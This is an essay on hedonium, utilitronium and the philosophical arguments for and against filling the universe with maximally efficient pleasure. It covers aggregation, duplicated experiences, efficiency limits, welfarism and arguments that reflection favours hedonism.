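# Hedonium and Other Single-Value Futures: Why Careful Reflection Can Endorse or Reject Them

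## What hedonium is, and what it means for reflection to endorse it

Hedonium is a hypothetical arrangement of matter and energy that produces the most pleasure per unit of resources. Nobody knows how to make it. Philosophers discuss it because a technically advanced civilization might one day control the resources of many galaxies, and some carefully reasoned moral views imply that it should turn nearly all of them into hedonium. Other equally careful views imply that a universe converted in this way would be close to worthless.

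Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, illustrate the disagreement with a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss but without meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who thinks a good life needs knowledge and friendship as well as enjoyment could think this future had lost almost everything of value. Someone who thinks only conscious experience matters could instead object to a future of people who strive and achieve, understand their world, enjoy its beauty and have company in it. They could call that richer future a tremendous waste, since the same resources could have supported happiness machines. The two can agree about what the machines are and how they feel, and still disagree about what is worth having.

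The disagreement makes little practical difference today. Money, education and health improve a life on every main account of well-being, so people who hold different accounts can mostly support the same policies. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this need not remain true. A civilization able to design new kinds of beings could supply bliss without knowledge or friendship, or satisfy every preference of a creature that feels very little. *Theories of well-being* (An Introduction to Utilitarianism, 2023) likewise warns that whether our descendants inherit a utopia or a dystopia may depend on which theory is correct.

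"Almost everything lost" can also have an exact meaning. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction the value 0 and a best feasible future the value 1, where "best feasible" means roughly the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Another future has the value 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as an even chance between the best feasible future and extinction. A critic who puts the universe of happiness machines at 0.01 should therefore prefer a 2 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of the machines. A hedonist who puts the striving, sociable future at 0.01 should prefer the same gamble to a guarantee of that future. On this scale the two verdicts are about as far apart as they can be, though some moral views don't fit on it because they leave some pairs of prospects unranked.

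### The word and its neighbours

The entry *Hedonium* on the Effective Altruism Forum credits the word to a blog post of 24 March 2012 by the researcher Carl Shulman. In that post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) considered extremely energy-efficient computers that could emulate animal nervous systems. He used "hedonium" for computing hardware that yields as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for hardware that yields as much pain as possible per unit of energy. He asked whether the two would be equally efficient, and by default he expected that they would be, on grounds of symmetry.

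The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the equation has a clear meaning. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One can invent a "fearon" and a "pridon", but nobody can say how many of each a joule would produce without first defining these units. A standard proposal takes the unit of pleasure to be a just noticeable difference, the smallest change a subject can detect. That might work, roughly, for a human volunteer in a laboratory. Its meaning is much less clear for purpose-built hardware, and an observer might not accept that a machine with a great many such differences had a great deal of pleasure. Knutsson's target is the comparison of pleasure with pain, but his worry also applies to the definition of hedonium, since "the most pleasure" presupposes that pleasure comes in amounts. The worry doesn't show that this presupposition is false, but anyone who says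 that hedonium is the best use of a galaxy needs to explain what there would be more of.

Knutsson also points out that hedonium need not be the most intense bliss possible. A utilitarian who cares about total pleasure would choose whatever design produces the most of it, which might be a huge number of mild pleasures side by side. It is an open question which design would do this.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines an artificial intelligence whose final goal is pleasure. It might first build computronium, matter organized in the best way for computation, and then use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To save resources, it would leave out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require. Memory, sensory perception, executive function and language could all be omitted, leaving little more than reward circuitry. It might also simulate the remaining minds coarsely,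 look up the results of common computations in a table rather than repeat them, or have many minds share most of their machinery. Such a "universe full of happiness" would not resemble a vast crowd of happy people. But if nothing can enjoy anything without some memory or perception, the most efficient pleasure-producer will have a richer mind than Bostrom's example suggests.

Two other names are in use, orgasmium and utilitronium. Orgasmium is an older synonym for hedonium. In January 2011, fourteen months before Shulman's post, contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, a community site for discussing rationality and AI, were already arguing over the orgasmium entry and whether the term meant the same thing as utilitronium. One contributor gave a good reason for keeping the words separate, which was that only orgasmium has to be sentient.

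Utilitronium is matter arranged to maximize whatever a given value system counts as utility. For a hedonistic utilitarian, it is hedonium. For a preference utilitarian, who wants as many satisfied preferences as possible, it would be something else, perhaps huge numbers of minds with easily satisfied desires. LessWrong's *Utilitronium* gives the example of a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent that values only paperclips and whose utilitronium is therefore paperclips. Usage is loose, however, and the philosopher David Pearce writes "utilitronium" where others would write "hedonium".

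The same LessWrong entry adds that for more complex values no homogeneous arrangement of matter is optimal, but this may not hold if those values are linear, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, give twice the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that on any linear view, some arrangement of resources must be the most valuable, and the best outcome contains as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or a whole planet with a history that spans epochs. Someone with complex values could therefore also end up wanting a repetitive universe, though with much larger repeated units.

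### What the two judges believe

The judge who approves of the happiness machines is a hedonist. Pummer (2017) defines hedonism as the view that only pleasure is good for individuals in its own right, and only pain is bad for them in its own right. Everything else matters through its effects on pleasure and pain. Suppose a woman spends years learning the cello and greatly enjoys playing it well, while her neighbour gets exactly the same enjoyment, for exactly as long, from a harmless pill. A hedonist would say that the two have gained equally.

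Pluralists, who hold that several things are good in themselves, disagree. They think the cellist has something good that her neighbour lacks, such as an achievement or an understanding of the music. (A pluralist who draws up a definite list of such goods holds an objective-list theory, as the critic of happiness machines does.) Pummer notes that most pluralists count pleasure among the goods, so their objection to hedonium is usually that pleasure is not the only good, and seldom that bliss is bad or trivial.

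Hedonism is a view about what makes a life go well, and by itself it gives nobody a reason to turn a galaxy into hedonium. An egoist can be a hedonist and care only about the pleasure in his own life. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the stronger view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, divides the classical version into the claims that people's fundamental moral obligation is to make the world as good as they can, that the world gets better just when the creatures in it become better off, and that creatures become better off just when they receive a greater balance of pleasure over pain. Suppose a town can pay for a concert that gives ten people an hour of enjoyment each, or an outing that gives four people three hours each, equally intense. The hedonistic utilitarian picks the outing because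 it produces twelve hours of enjoyment rather than ten. Favoring a universe of hedonium takes further premises about scale and about whether new beings count as much as existing ones.

Someone can also want some hedonium without wanting a universe of it. The EA Forum post *illusionists should try to build hedonium* proposes a research programme to work out what pleasure is in material terms and eventually produce simple happy systems. Its author holds that happiness is good, other things equal, and that people should make lots of it if they can do so cheaply and without major sacrifices elsewhere. But the author rejects filling the universe with hedonium at the expense of every other source of value. So the dispute is really over what happens when hedonium replaces everything else, not whether it has any value.

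The remaining term, idealization, means any procedure that turns a person's present values into the values they would hold under better conditions. Those conditions might be full information or a very long period of reflection, and the choice between them matters. People's present wishes are often a poor guide to what they value, because they are missing facts or haven't thought for long. Say a man wants to move to the coast for the quiet, unaware that an airport is about to open there. If he knew, he would want to stay where he is, and it seems sensible for a friend who cares about him to go by the informed wish. The same idea can be used to judge the far future, by counting a future as good if present people would approve of it after ideal reflection. This test is appealing because nobody has to settle today whether hedonism is true.

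### Chosen and unchosen simplicity

A universe devoted to one thing could come about without any reflection. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this might happen. In one, people upload their minds to computers and begin to outsource mental work they used to do themselves, starting with arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them. The result could be a very wealthy and complex society in which nothing is conscious, so nobody benefits. In the other, the workers remain conscious, but competition has left them only endless drudgery aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom presents both outcomes as possibilities rather than predictions, to challenge the assumption that evolution leads somewhere good.

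Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a world like this an evolutionary future, one that competition between actors pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmland feeds more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farmers came to outnumber foragers and tended to win fights over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced, and probably few people would have voted for the change, but no one could hold a vote. Assadi also sketches a version for space, in which settlers who spend resources on anything besides making more settlers gradually lose out, until the universe belongs to agents that mainly want to copy themselves.

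Hedonium is very unlikely to arise in this way. Competition favors traits that help a creature survive and spread, and undifferentiated bliss does not help with either. Pearce (2019) argues in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* that any mind's intelligence depends on sensitivity to better and worse, which a creature loses if it finds everything uniformly rewarding. He expects selection to work against constant ecstasy, but thinks a life that varies between good and very good could be adaptive and last indefinitely. So if a universe of hedonium ever exists, some agent will almost certainly have built it on purpose.

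It matters why agents create hedonium. Somebody might do it by mistake, by carelessly programming a machine to "maximize happiness", but that would be an engineering disaster and no evidence about anyone's values. The relevant case is one in which agents think as carefully as they can about what is good, conclude that only pleasure is, and act on that conclusion. Their universe might look as monotonous as one simplified by evolutionary competition. But nobody judged the competitive outcome to be good, so a critic can deplore it without contradicting anyone. When agents have chosen a simple universe after careful reflection, a critic has to explain what is wrong with their judgement.

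Competition and choice can be hard to separate. As Assadi notes, competition may change what actors value before they get to choose, and so influence their choice. Beings with strange desires shaped by a million years of selection might reflect impeccably and still start from values that no one alive today holds. The test applies most clearly when reflection starts from the values of present people.

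Pearce reports that the prospect of hedonium leaves almost everyone cold, even though a classical utilitarian seems committed to it. Part of his explanation is that people imagine they would no longer exist as themselves to enjoy the bliss. But he points out that nobody complains that sexual ecstasy lasts too long because it interrupts their sense of personal identity, and asks why a far better and longer version should repel them. One could conclude that people's coldness is a prejudice that reflection ought to remove, or that classical utilitarianism is false because it endorses something they don't want. The LessWrong entry on hedonium records both responses, noting that some people think it would be good to tile the universe with it, while others cite its undesirability as proof that not everything people value reduces to happiness.

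Readers disagreed about hedonium in the comments on *what i did in the hedonium shockwave*, a LessWrong short story in which a six-year-old looks forward to the wave that will convert her world. One commenter thought a universe of the best possible experience was clearly better than quadrillions of particular people leading wonderful lives, but that converting anyone by force was wrong. Another objected that the universe might have some purpose besides well-being that no one could discover in a universe of pure bliss. A third suggested that it might be right to override what people want now if, after ideal reflection, they would regret not having been converted sooner. That proposal works only if reflection leads everyone to the same conclusion, though these comments can't show whether ideal reflection would.

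Careful reflection may not lead everyone to the same verdict on hedonium. Imagine two people who know all the relevant facts, have heard every argument, and have had unlimited time to think. One becomes a hedonistic utilitarian and endorses hedonium, while the other becomes a pluralist and rejects it, and neither has skipped a step. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that a person can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and has to create that self actively, often in the present. If he is right, there may be no already settled verdict for either of them to discover through reflection. And if both verdicts survive reflection, what does it mean to say that a future is "endorsed on reflection"?

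## From valuing pleasure to filling the universe with it

A hedonist can have several reasons for not wanting a universe of hedonium. She might care only about people who are already alive. She might think that a small population in bliss is as good as a vast one, or that bliss requires a mind about as large and expensive as a human's. To get from her view of pleasure to the conversion of galaxies, she needs six premises:

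1. Only pleasure is good in itself, and only pain is bad in itself.
2. The value of a future is the sum of the values of the experiences in it.
3. Identical copies of an experience count in full, and it doesn't matter whose experience it is or what physical system runs it.
4. Some small arrangement of matter yields far more pleasure per unit of resources than rich lives do.
5. Returns do not fall at scale, so the billionth unit of resources adds as much value as the first.
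6. The best outcome is the one to choose.

Suppose that one unit of resources can support either rich lives, with work, friends and memories, that contain 10 units of pleasure in total, or hedonium that contains 10,000. A civilization with 100 units of resources could then have 1,000 units of pleasure in rich lives or 1,000,000 as hedonium. If it kept 1 per cent of its resources for rich lives and converted the rest to hedonium, it would have 990,010 units of pleasure, just under 1 per cent less than the maximum. If it started with only rich lives and converted 1 per cent of its resources, its total would rise from 1,000 to 10,990.

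More generally, if hedonium yields k times as much pleasure as rich lives, reserving a share s of the resources for rich lives costs s × (1 − 1/k) of the best possible total. The reserve never costs more than its share. But the value of a universe with no hedonium in it depends heavily on k:

| Pleasure from hedonium, compared with rich lives on the same resources | Value of a universe of rich lives, compared with one of hedonium | Cost of reserving 1% for rich lives |
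| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% | 0.999% |
| 10 times as much | 10% | 0.9% |
| Twice as much | 50% | 0.5% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilization from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies, so a hedonist willing to give up 1 per cent of them could leave 200 million alone. Pearce has suggested a compromise that gives up much less, in which hedonium spreads everywhere except for a negligible island of minds that go on living wonderful lives. He expects that most objectors wouldn't mind, just as people today wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon into hedonium.

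Whether only pleasure is good is a large dispute of its own. The other five premises can each fail even if it is.

### Adding experiences together

Hedonists can disagree about how the pleasures in different lives combine. One who ranks futures by the average pleasure per life would see no point in filling the universe, because one blissful being would be as good as a galaxy of them. Another might hold a critical-level view, on which a new life improves the world only if its total well-being exceeds some threshold. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on this view, a future of happy but very short-lived beings could have negative value. Suppose the threshold is 100 units of pleasure, each hedonium mind enjoys 5 units before it ends, and one unit of resources makes 2,000 of these minds. Each mind then counts as −95, and the total is −190,000.

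The average view really does remove the reason to fill the universe. The critical-level view mostly changes the design. An engineer could link the moments of bliss into longer-lived minds that enjoy 10,000 units each, and every one of those would be far above the threshold. (This assumes there is some fact about which moments belong to the same mind, which is doubtful if the minds have no memory.)

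A more familiar objection is that adding up pleasures ignores the boundaries between people. As the textbook article *Separateness of persons* explains, someone who accepts a harm now for a greater benefit later is compensated, whereas someone who suffers for another person's benefit is not. In *Separate people have independent value*, however, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) argues that only views on which torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one to death fully respect people's separateness. His argument is persuasive about harms to people who exist, but one can accept it and still refuse to add up benefits to beings who would otherwise never exist, which the case for hedonium also requires.

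### Whether a copy adds anything

A universe of hedonium might repeat the same conscious state an astronomical number of times. Whether the repetition adds pleasure depends on how we count experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. Duplication is the thesis that there are two experiences, though no one could tell them apart from the inside. Unification is the thesis that there is only one, which both brains produce. If Unification is true, identical copies of a piece of hedonium add no pleasure.

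Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by showing what follows from denying it. If someone copied a brain in severe pain, then on Unification the copy would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to object. The consequences are worse if the universe is infinite, which he thinks quite likely given the cosmological evidence. Chance processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so on Unification nobody could cause any pain or pleasure that wouldn't have existed anyway.

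He also argues that Unification would make scientific measurements useless as evidence in an infinite universe. If the background radiation of space has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, nearly everyone who measures it will read 2.7, and only a few observers will read 3.1. But on Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, however many observers have it. In an infinite universe, the misleading experiences would therefore be as frequent as the correct ones, so a reading of 2.7 would not be evidence of the true temperature.

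Bruno (2008), a contributor to an online mailing list, called the ethical part of this argument wishful thinking. It would be awful if our actions made no difference to what anyone feels, but that doesn't show that they make a difference. This objection would be fair if the dispute were about an ordinary physical fact. But both sides agree that there are two brains doing the same thing, and Bostrom suggests that how we should act and reason about two experiences is part of what it means to count them as two. The argument about evidence is also harder to dismiss, because anyone who gives up on measurement must also give up the cosmology that made the universe look infinite.

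Bostrom could find only one published defense of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap their matching parts, one small piece at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you start out as one of the brains, you don't cross the table at any step, yet you finish on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that this may be a puzzle about persons, but it doesn't change the number of experiences. At every stage there are two working brains and, according to Duplication, two streams of experience.

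Duplication has an odd consequence for anyone making hedonium. Bostrom imagines sliding a thin insulating sheet lengthwise through every wire and component of a conscious computer built of copper wire. Before this, current blocked in one half of a wire could flow through the other half. Afterwards the halves work independently, and the strength of the current doesn't affect the computation, so there are two computers and two minds. A builder could apparently double the pleasure by slicing the same hardware in two, and could keep slicing until the parts became unreliable.

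A machine whose components follow the program only with a certain probability may still happen to run it correctly. Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary to name an exact level of reliability at which such a machine starts to have experiences, and he suggests that it might generate 0.85 of an experience that feels exactly like a whole one. Some readers will find it hard to believe that better insulation could make the universe better while nothing in it felt any different. That is a reasonable worry about counting copies, though Bostrom points out that unreliable machines raise the problem of fractional experiences even for those who reject Duplication.

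Rejecting Duplication probably wouldn't save the rich lives. A hedonist who accepted Unification could make each piece of hedonium slightly different. A mind with 300 independent on-off elements has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, and only a tiny fraction of them would need to be blissful for this to work.

Filling the universe with pleasure also requires hardware that can feel it. To support the view that machines can be conscious, Reducing Suffering's *Which computations do I care about* recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. Scientists replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that behave identically. If the person's experience faded along the way, he might still report bright red while seeing a tepid pink. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong, and concludes that the silicon brain would feel what the original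 felt. Bostrom objects that the quantity of experience could shrink while its quality stayed the same, leaving the person nothing to notice. So even a hedonist who is quite sure that it doesn't matter what a happy mind is made of may not know how much happiness a particular machine contains.

### Pleasure and the individuals who feel it

Critics often say that utilitarians treat people as containers for pleasure, and hedonium looks like the purest case of this. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, agrees that some utilitarians do this. A "utility fundamentalist" wants the universe to contain pleasure and not pain, so when she relieves Bob's agony, helping Bob is a side effect. A welfarist relieves the agony because it is bad for Bob. If both became convinced that some pain was good for Bob in itself, the welfarist would no longer have any basic reason to remove it, but the utility fundamentalist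 would still want it gone.

Being a welfarist isn't quite enough. Chappell describes Connie, who has enough antivenom to save one of two poisoned people. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels as indifferent as she would between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. He thinks she is making a deep moral mistake, because each person's welfare is a separate good and she ought to feel torn. He defends a form of utilitarianism on which we should still make trade-offs between people, but regret the loss for the sake of the person who bears it.

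*Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar's objection that nobody could value total well-being for itself and individual well-being only as a means to it, since the total just is all the individual well-being taken together. But Chappell gives an example in which people seem to do something similar. If a massage would be equally pleasant on either foot, you won't care which foot gets it. You want the pleasure, and pleasure in the left foot matters to you only as one way of making up the amount. Connie sees the two victims' well-being in the same way, as interchangeable contributions to the total.

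This affects how a utilitarian should feel about hedonium more than whether she should make it. Chappell's utilitarian weighs the same quantities, so if the other premises hold, she would still convert the galaxies, but with regret. Chappell suggests that she can also count death as worse than the loss of future pleasure, because it thwarts people's plans and projects. But that added harm to several billion people would be small compared with the pleasure in 20 billion galaxies of hedonium.

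Welfarism would make a bigger difference if there were nobody in the hedonium to benefit, because a welfarist, unlike a utility fundamentalist, wouldn't value bliss that belonged to no one. The stripped-down reward circuits that Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence* have no memory or language, and it is unclear whether such a circuit is an individual for whom anything can be good.

Another problem is that hedonium benefits only beings who don't exist yet. Chappell concedes that perhaps one can't want a merely possible person to be happy for that person's own sake, since there is no such person. He thinks one can still want it for the sake of the world. For example, you might want Bill and Max each to have a happy child, and regret the absence of whichever child is never born. He leaves open whether existing people should come first. A hedonist who puts them first would try to give everyone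 alive as much pleasure as possible, and might not need most of the other galaxies to do so.

### How much pleasure a joule can buy

The claim that hedonium would be far more efficient than rich lives is a forecast about technology that nobody has. Shulman considered the possibility of very efficient computers and of pleasures far more intense than any we know. Knutsson objects to the sums involved, though he doesn't dispute that future beings could each feel more pleasure, and more pain, than a human can.

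Shulman supported his view that pleasure and pain are equally efficient by appealing to the choices that agents make and to the number of neurons, or their equivalents, that each feeling involves. Knutsson replies that we must know what makes a quantity of pleasure equal to a quantity of pain before we can compare the neurons behind them. He also notes that a figure for pleasure per joule leaves out the resources needed to produce the hardware. Machines for pain might be easier to make than machines for pleasure, even if both ran equally efficiently.

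Comparing hedonium with rich lives is somewhat easier, because it needs no exchange rate between pleasure and pain. The resources needed to invent hedonium would hardly matter once a civilization had spread it over many galaxies. But Knutsson's worry about units applies here too.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, by Magnus Vinding (2022), raises the possibility that no pleasure is greater than perfect contentment. Some Epicureans hold that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. And if people are driven mainly by needs and desires, rather than drawn towards pleasures, there may be nothing better to feel once those needs and desires are met. A perfectly contented gardener would then already feel as good as anything can. Hedonium might still take up less space and use fewer resources than the gardener, but its pleasure couldn't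 be more intense.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make an argument that doesn't depend on any particular design. They expect value per unit of resources to be fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses of resources are enormously better than nearly all the others. Wealth, city size and scientific citations are distributed like this, and the quality of experience may be too. In one survey they cite, people compared their most intense experience with their second most intense, and over half put the ratio at two or more. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he would have made the trade, but his brain was much like everyone else's, and experiences could vary far more across all possible minds. They add that someone unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should plan as though it is, because averaging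 a thin-tailed guess with a fat-tailed one gives a fat tail.

The survey is weak evidence, since nobody can check what a respondent means by "twice as intense", but it does bear on efficiency. A human brain uses roughly the same power whether a person is bored or ecstatic, so large differences in pleasure are also large differences in pleasure per joule. The argument can't show that the best arrangement is small. To show that, a hedonist must also claim that much of what makes a life rich, such as language or the memory of old friends, uses resources without producing much pleasure.

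A fat tail also doesn't mean that every future is either near-best or near-worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* finds that the superiority of the best goods gives no strong grounds for that thesis. One reason is that different groups might divide the resources, and if hedonists got a third of the galaxies, they could achieve about a third of the best possible total.

### How much mind a pleasure needs

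*Hedonium's semantic problem* (Armstrong, 2015) begins with a very crude form of hedonium, a program that sets a variable called "My_happiness" to its maximum and repeats that it has ultimate happiness. If that label made the program happy, then a change in English that swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering" would turn the happiest possible universe into the most miserable one, even though nothing in the machines had changed. That is absurd, so the label can't be what makes the program happy.

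Armstrong thinks that the symbols in a mind get their meaning by corresponding to things in reality, and that this takes a lot of machinery. To remember, a creature has to store, retrieve and use memories. To expect something, it has to be capable of surprise, and its expectations should sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. A program that repeats the same blissful second forever gets the same result every time, so it doesn't really expect anything. He concludes that genuine hedonium would have to be much larger than people tend to assume, and might need choices, exploration and contact with others. He probably wouldn't object to a universe of such creatures, made as happy as possible, but he isn't sure "hedonium" is the best word for them.

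Armstrong's argument seems most convincing for pleasures that are about something, such as pride in a daughter's graduation. The pleasure of a warm bath is less obviously about anything, and a mouse might feel it as fully as a person does. Even if Armstrong is right about every pleasure, he has shown only that hedonium has a minimum size, though that could matter a great deal. If the smallest genuinely happy mind needed half the resources of an equally happy rich life, a universe of rich lives would have half the value of the best possible universe, and a hedonist could no longer call it nearly worthless.

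Pearce also wants complex minds, for different reasons. He hopes for life animated by "gradients of intelligent bliss". People would still feel better at some times than at others, and the differences would guide them much as pleasure and pain do now, but their low points would be better than anyone's best moments today. Hedonium, as he pictures it, is a uniform sublime feeling that isn't about anything. Raising a person's normal level of happiness also seems to leave most of her values and memories in place, so gradients avoid the loss of self that puts people off hedonium.

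It is uncertain whether minds could run on gradients of bliss. In the standard theory of learning from rewards, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, at least when the learner can't change how long the task lasts. This suggests that a learner needs differences in reward but could do without pain. Yet animals evolved to feel both pleasure and pain. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* expresses great confusion about why, and considers it unlikely that our robot descendants would choose to build such minds even if they could.

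For a classical utilitarian, the gradients are a loss. A mind that divides its time evenly between 80 and 100 units of pleasure averages only 90, and it also uses resources for perception and judgement. Pearce points out that such a utilitarian can't dismiss undifferentiated bliss just because the technology may be millennia away, since future pleasure counts as much as present pleasure. But he thinks that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians must work for intelligent bliss. A mind in uniform ecstasy would be no good at building hedonium or at looking after it, if it needs looking after, so other minds would have to do that work.

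### Perfecting one planet or moving to the next

In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) considers self-replicating robots that spread through space and produce pleasure as they go. He argues that they would create more total welfare by producing a mix of mediocre experiences than by turning each planet into the best hedonium possible, because each further improvement in an experience takes more resources than the last.

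For example, suppose it takes 4 units of resources to reach a planet and another p² units to raise its pleasure to p, up to a maximum of 10. Perfecting a planet then takes 104 units, so with 1,040 units the robots can perfect ten planets, which yields 100 units of pleasure. If they stop at a pleasure of 2, each planet takes only 8 units, so the same resources cover 130 planets and yield 260 units of pleasure.

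The robots need somewhere else to go. If they could reach only ten planets, they should perfect all ten. Trammell adds that spreading out has diminishing returns over a finite period, so the robots would generally bring each place closer to the maximum. Pearce expects the accelerating expansion of the universe to limit how far hedonium could spread, and this limit would also favor bringing each place closer to the maximum.

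Trammell's argument challenges the popular image of hedonium more than it weakens the case for making it. If mild pleasures yield the most pleasure for the resources used, hedonium would be mild. His assumption that each increase in intensity takes more resources than the last also doesn't imply that returns fall at the largest scales. In the example, 130 planets give exactly twice as much pleasure as 65. Moorhouse and MacAskill think returns would be roughly constant at such scales because large enough regions of the universe are much alike.

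Value could level off even if the amount of pleasure keeps growing. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling however many resources a civilization uses. Suppose P units of pleasure have a value of P/(P + 100), so the ceiling is 1. The 1,000 units in the universe of rich lives are then worth about 0.91, and the 1,000,000 units of hedonium are worth about 0.9999. Hedonium is still better, but choosing the rich lives gives up less than a tenth of the available value.

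This works only if the ceiling applies to what humanity itself adds. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the universe as a whole is probably vast, perhaps infinite, and probably contains a great many other civilizations. If the ceiling applies to all of it, humanity can move the total only a tiny distance along the curve, and any smooth curve is almost straight over such a distance. A separate ceiling for humanity avoids this problem, but using one can mean ranking one option above another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value.

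### Choosing the best outcome

Someone can think one outcome is better than another and still think it wrong to bring the better one about. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this point about gambles. They describe a "Common-sense utopia", a free, happy and diverse society of about a hundred billion people at any time, and compare a guarantee of it with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is far better. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have only one twenty-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, so the gamble would be worth roughly 200,000 times as much as a guarantee of that society. But a person could accept this arithmetic and still refuse the gamble because they think nobody may take such a risk with other people's lives.

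The same goes for converting inhabited worlds. According to HedWeb, Pearce's website, classical utilitarianism would oblige a future superintelligence to destroy even a blissful civilization and replace it with hedonium. A hedonist who believes that people have a right not to be killed can deny this obligation without changing her mind about which outcome is better. But her universe might still look much the same, because most of those 20 billion galaxies are empty, as far as anyone knows, and a right not to be killed gives her no reason to leave them empty.

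## Arguments that careful reflection favours hedonism

Anyone who wants to fill those empty galaxies with hedonium must believe that only pleasure is good in itself, and few people start out believing this. Consider a nurse who values her friends, her skill at her job and her knowledge of history, as well as enjoyment. If someone asks why she values her friends, she talks about laughing with them and how lonely she was before they met. If asked about her job, she mentions her patients' relief. After enough questions like these, she may start to suspect that feelings were what mattered to her all along.

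She might be wrong, since feelings may just be the easiest part of a friendship to describe. But philosophers have given three arguments that could turn her suspicion into a considered view. The first is that we know the value of pleasure directly. The second is that evolution and culture explain away our belief in other goods. The third is that a single value explains most of our judgements more simply than several do. Most pluralists already accept that pleasure is good, so these arguments support hedonium only if they show that nothing else is good.

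### Knowing pleasure from the inside

Someone who sinks into a hot bath doesn't need evidence that it feels good. The acquaintance argument starts from this kind of knowledge:

1. By feeling pleasure, we know directly that it is good.
2. We don't know the goodness of anything else in this way.
3. We should believe that something is good in itself only if we know its goodness in this way.
4. So we should believe that only pleasure is good in itself.

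Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, argues that pleasure and goodness are linked by definition. She imagines a scientist who lists every quality of conscious experience. Besides colors, sounds and smells, the scientist finds two qualities that she can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that a full description of experience already contains facts about value, and that "good in itself" means having the felt quality that pleasant experiences share. On her view, a creature that had never felt pleasure or pain might still pursue things, but it wouldn't understand what makes something worth pursuing.

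The usual objection to such definitions comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "Is pleasure good?" seems like a real question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not, so "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing. Rawlette replies that people hear the first question as one about overall goodness. For example, a torturer's enjoyment is good as a feeling, but the disposition behind it does so much harm that nobody should want people to have it. But she thinks it would be incoherent to say that pleasant feelings are bad in themselves in every way.

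That seems right, and it supports the claim that pleasure is good. But if "good in itself" meant "pleasant", as in her definition, then "knowledge is good in itself, even when nobody enjoys it" should sound as confused as "this stone is pleasant, though nobody feels anything". The sentence about knowledge may be false, but it doesn't sound confused.

In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu argues that when we attend to pleasure, introspection leads us to believe that pleasure is good. He holds that we should trust this belief because introspection is very reliable about what experiences are like. It shows us, for example, that sounds have volume. He measures the reliability of a way of forming beliefs by the share of those beliefs that are true. He compares trusting introspection about pleasure to Galileo trusting his telescope about Jupiter's moons, which Galileo had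 good reason to do because the telescope was accurate about distant objects on Earth.

In a 2022 essay, Carlsmith objects that "pleasure feels good" and "people ought to promote pleasure" are different claims, and that introspection supports only the first. He imagines a nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, agreeing that pleasure feels good and that nobody can be mistaken about how it feels. The nihilist still doesn't see why this means anyone should promote it.

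How the objection works depends on what goodness is. If goodness is something over and above the natural world, a person who feels pleasure is in touch with the pleasure, but not with the further fact that it is good. Carlsmith points out that if this extra property belonged to eating bricks instead, we would have the same experiences and beliefs about pleasure. A hedonist could reply that we also have a special faculty for detecting value, but a pluralist could claim to detect the value of friendship with the same faculty.

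If goodness is instead an ordinary natural property, the hedonist has to show that this property is pleasantness, and direct acquaintance with pleasure doesn't show that. Carlsmith's example is Wendell, who sees a neighbor kidnap a physicist and put her in a machine she had expressly refused to enter, which gives her more pleasure than her real life. Wendell is convinced that this is wrong, and also that the pleasure of his hot bath is good. A hedonist tells him to keep only the belief about the bath, because he is directly acquainted with its pleasantness and goodness is pleasantness. Wendell asks how he is supposed to know that goodness is pleasantness, since he can't learn this by paying closer attention to the bath.

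Rawlette would deny that anyone can separate how pain feels from the reason to avoid it. She cites Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could no longer feel pain in their hands and feet. The patients carried on even when the sensors warned them that they were injuring themselves. Brand then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off. Rawlette infers that a useful warning has to be both felt and motivating, and that pain is both because it is bad in itself.

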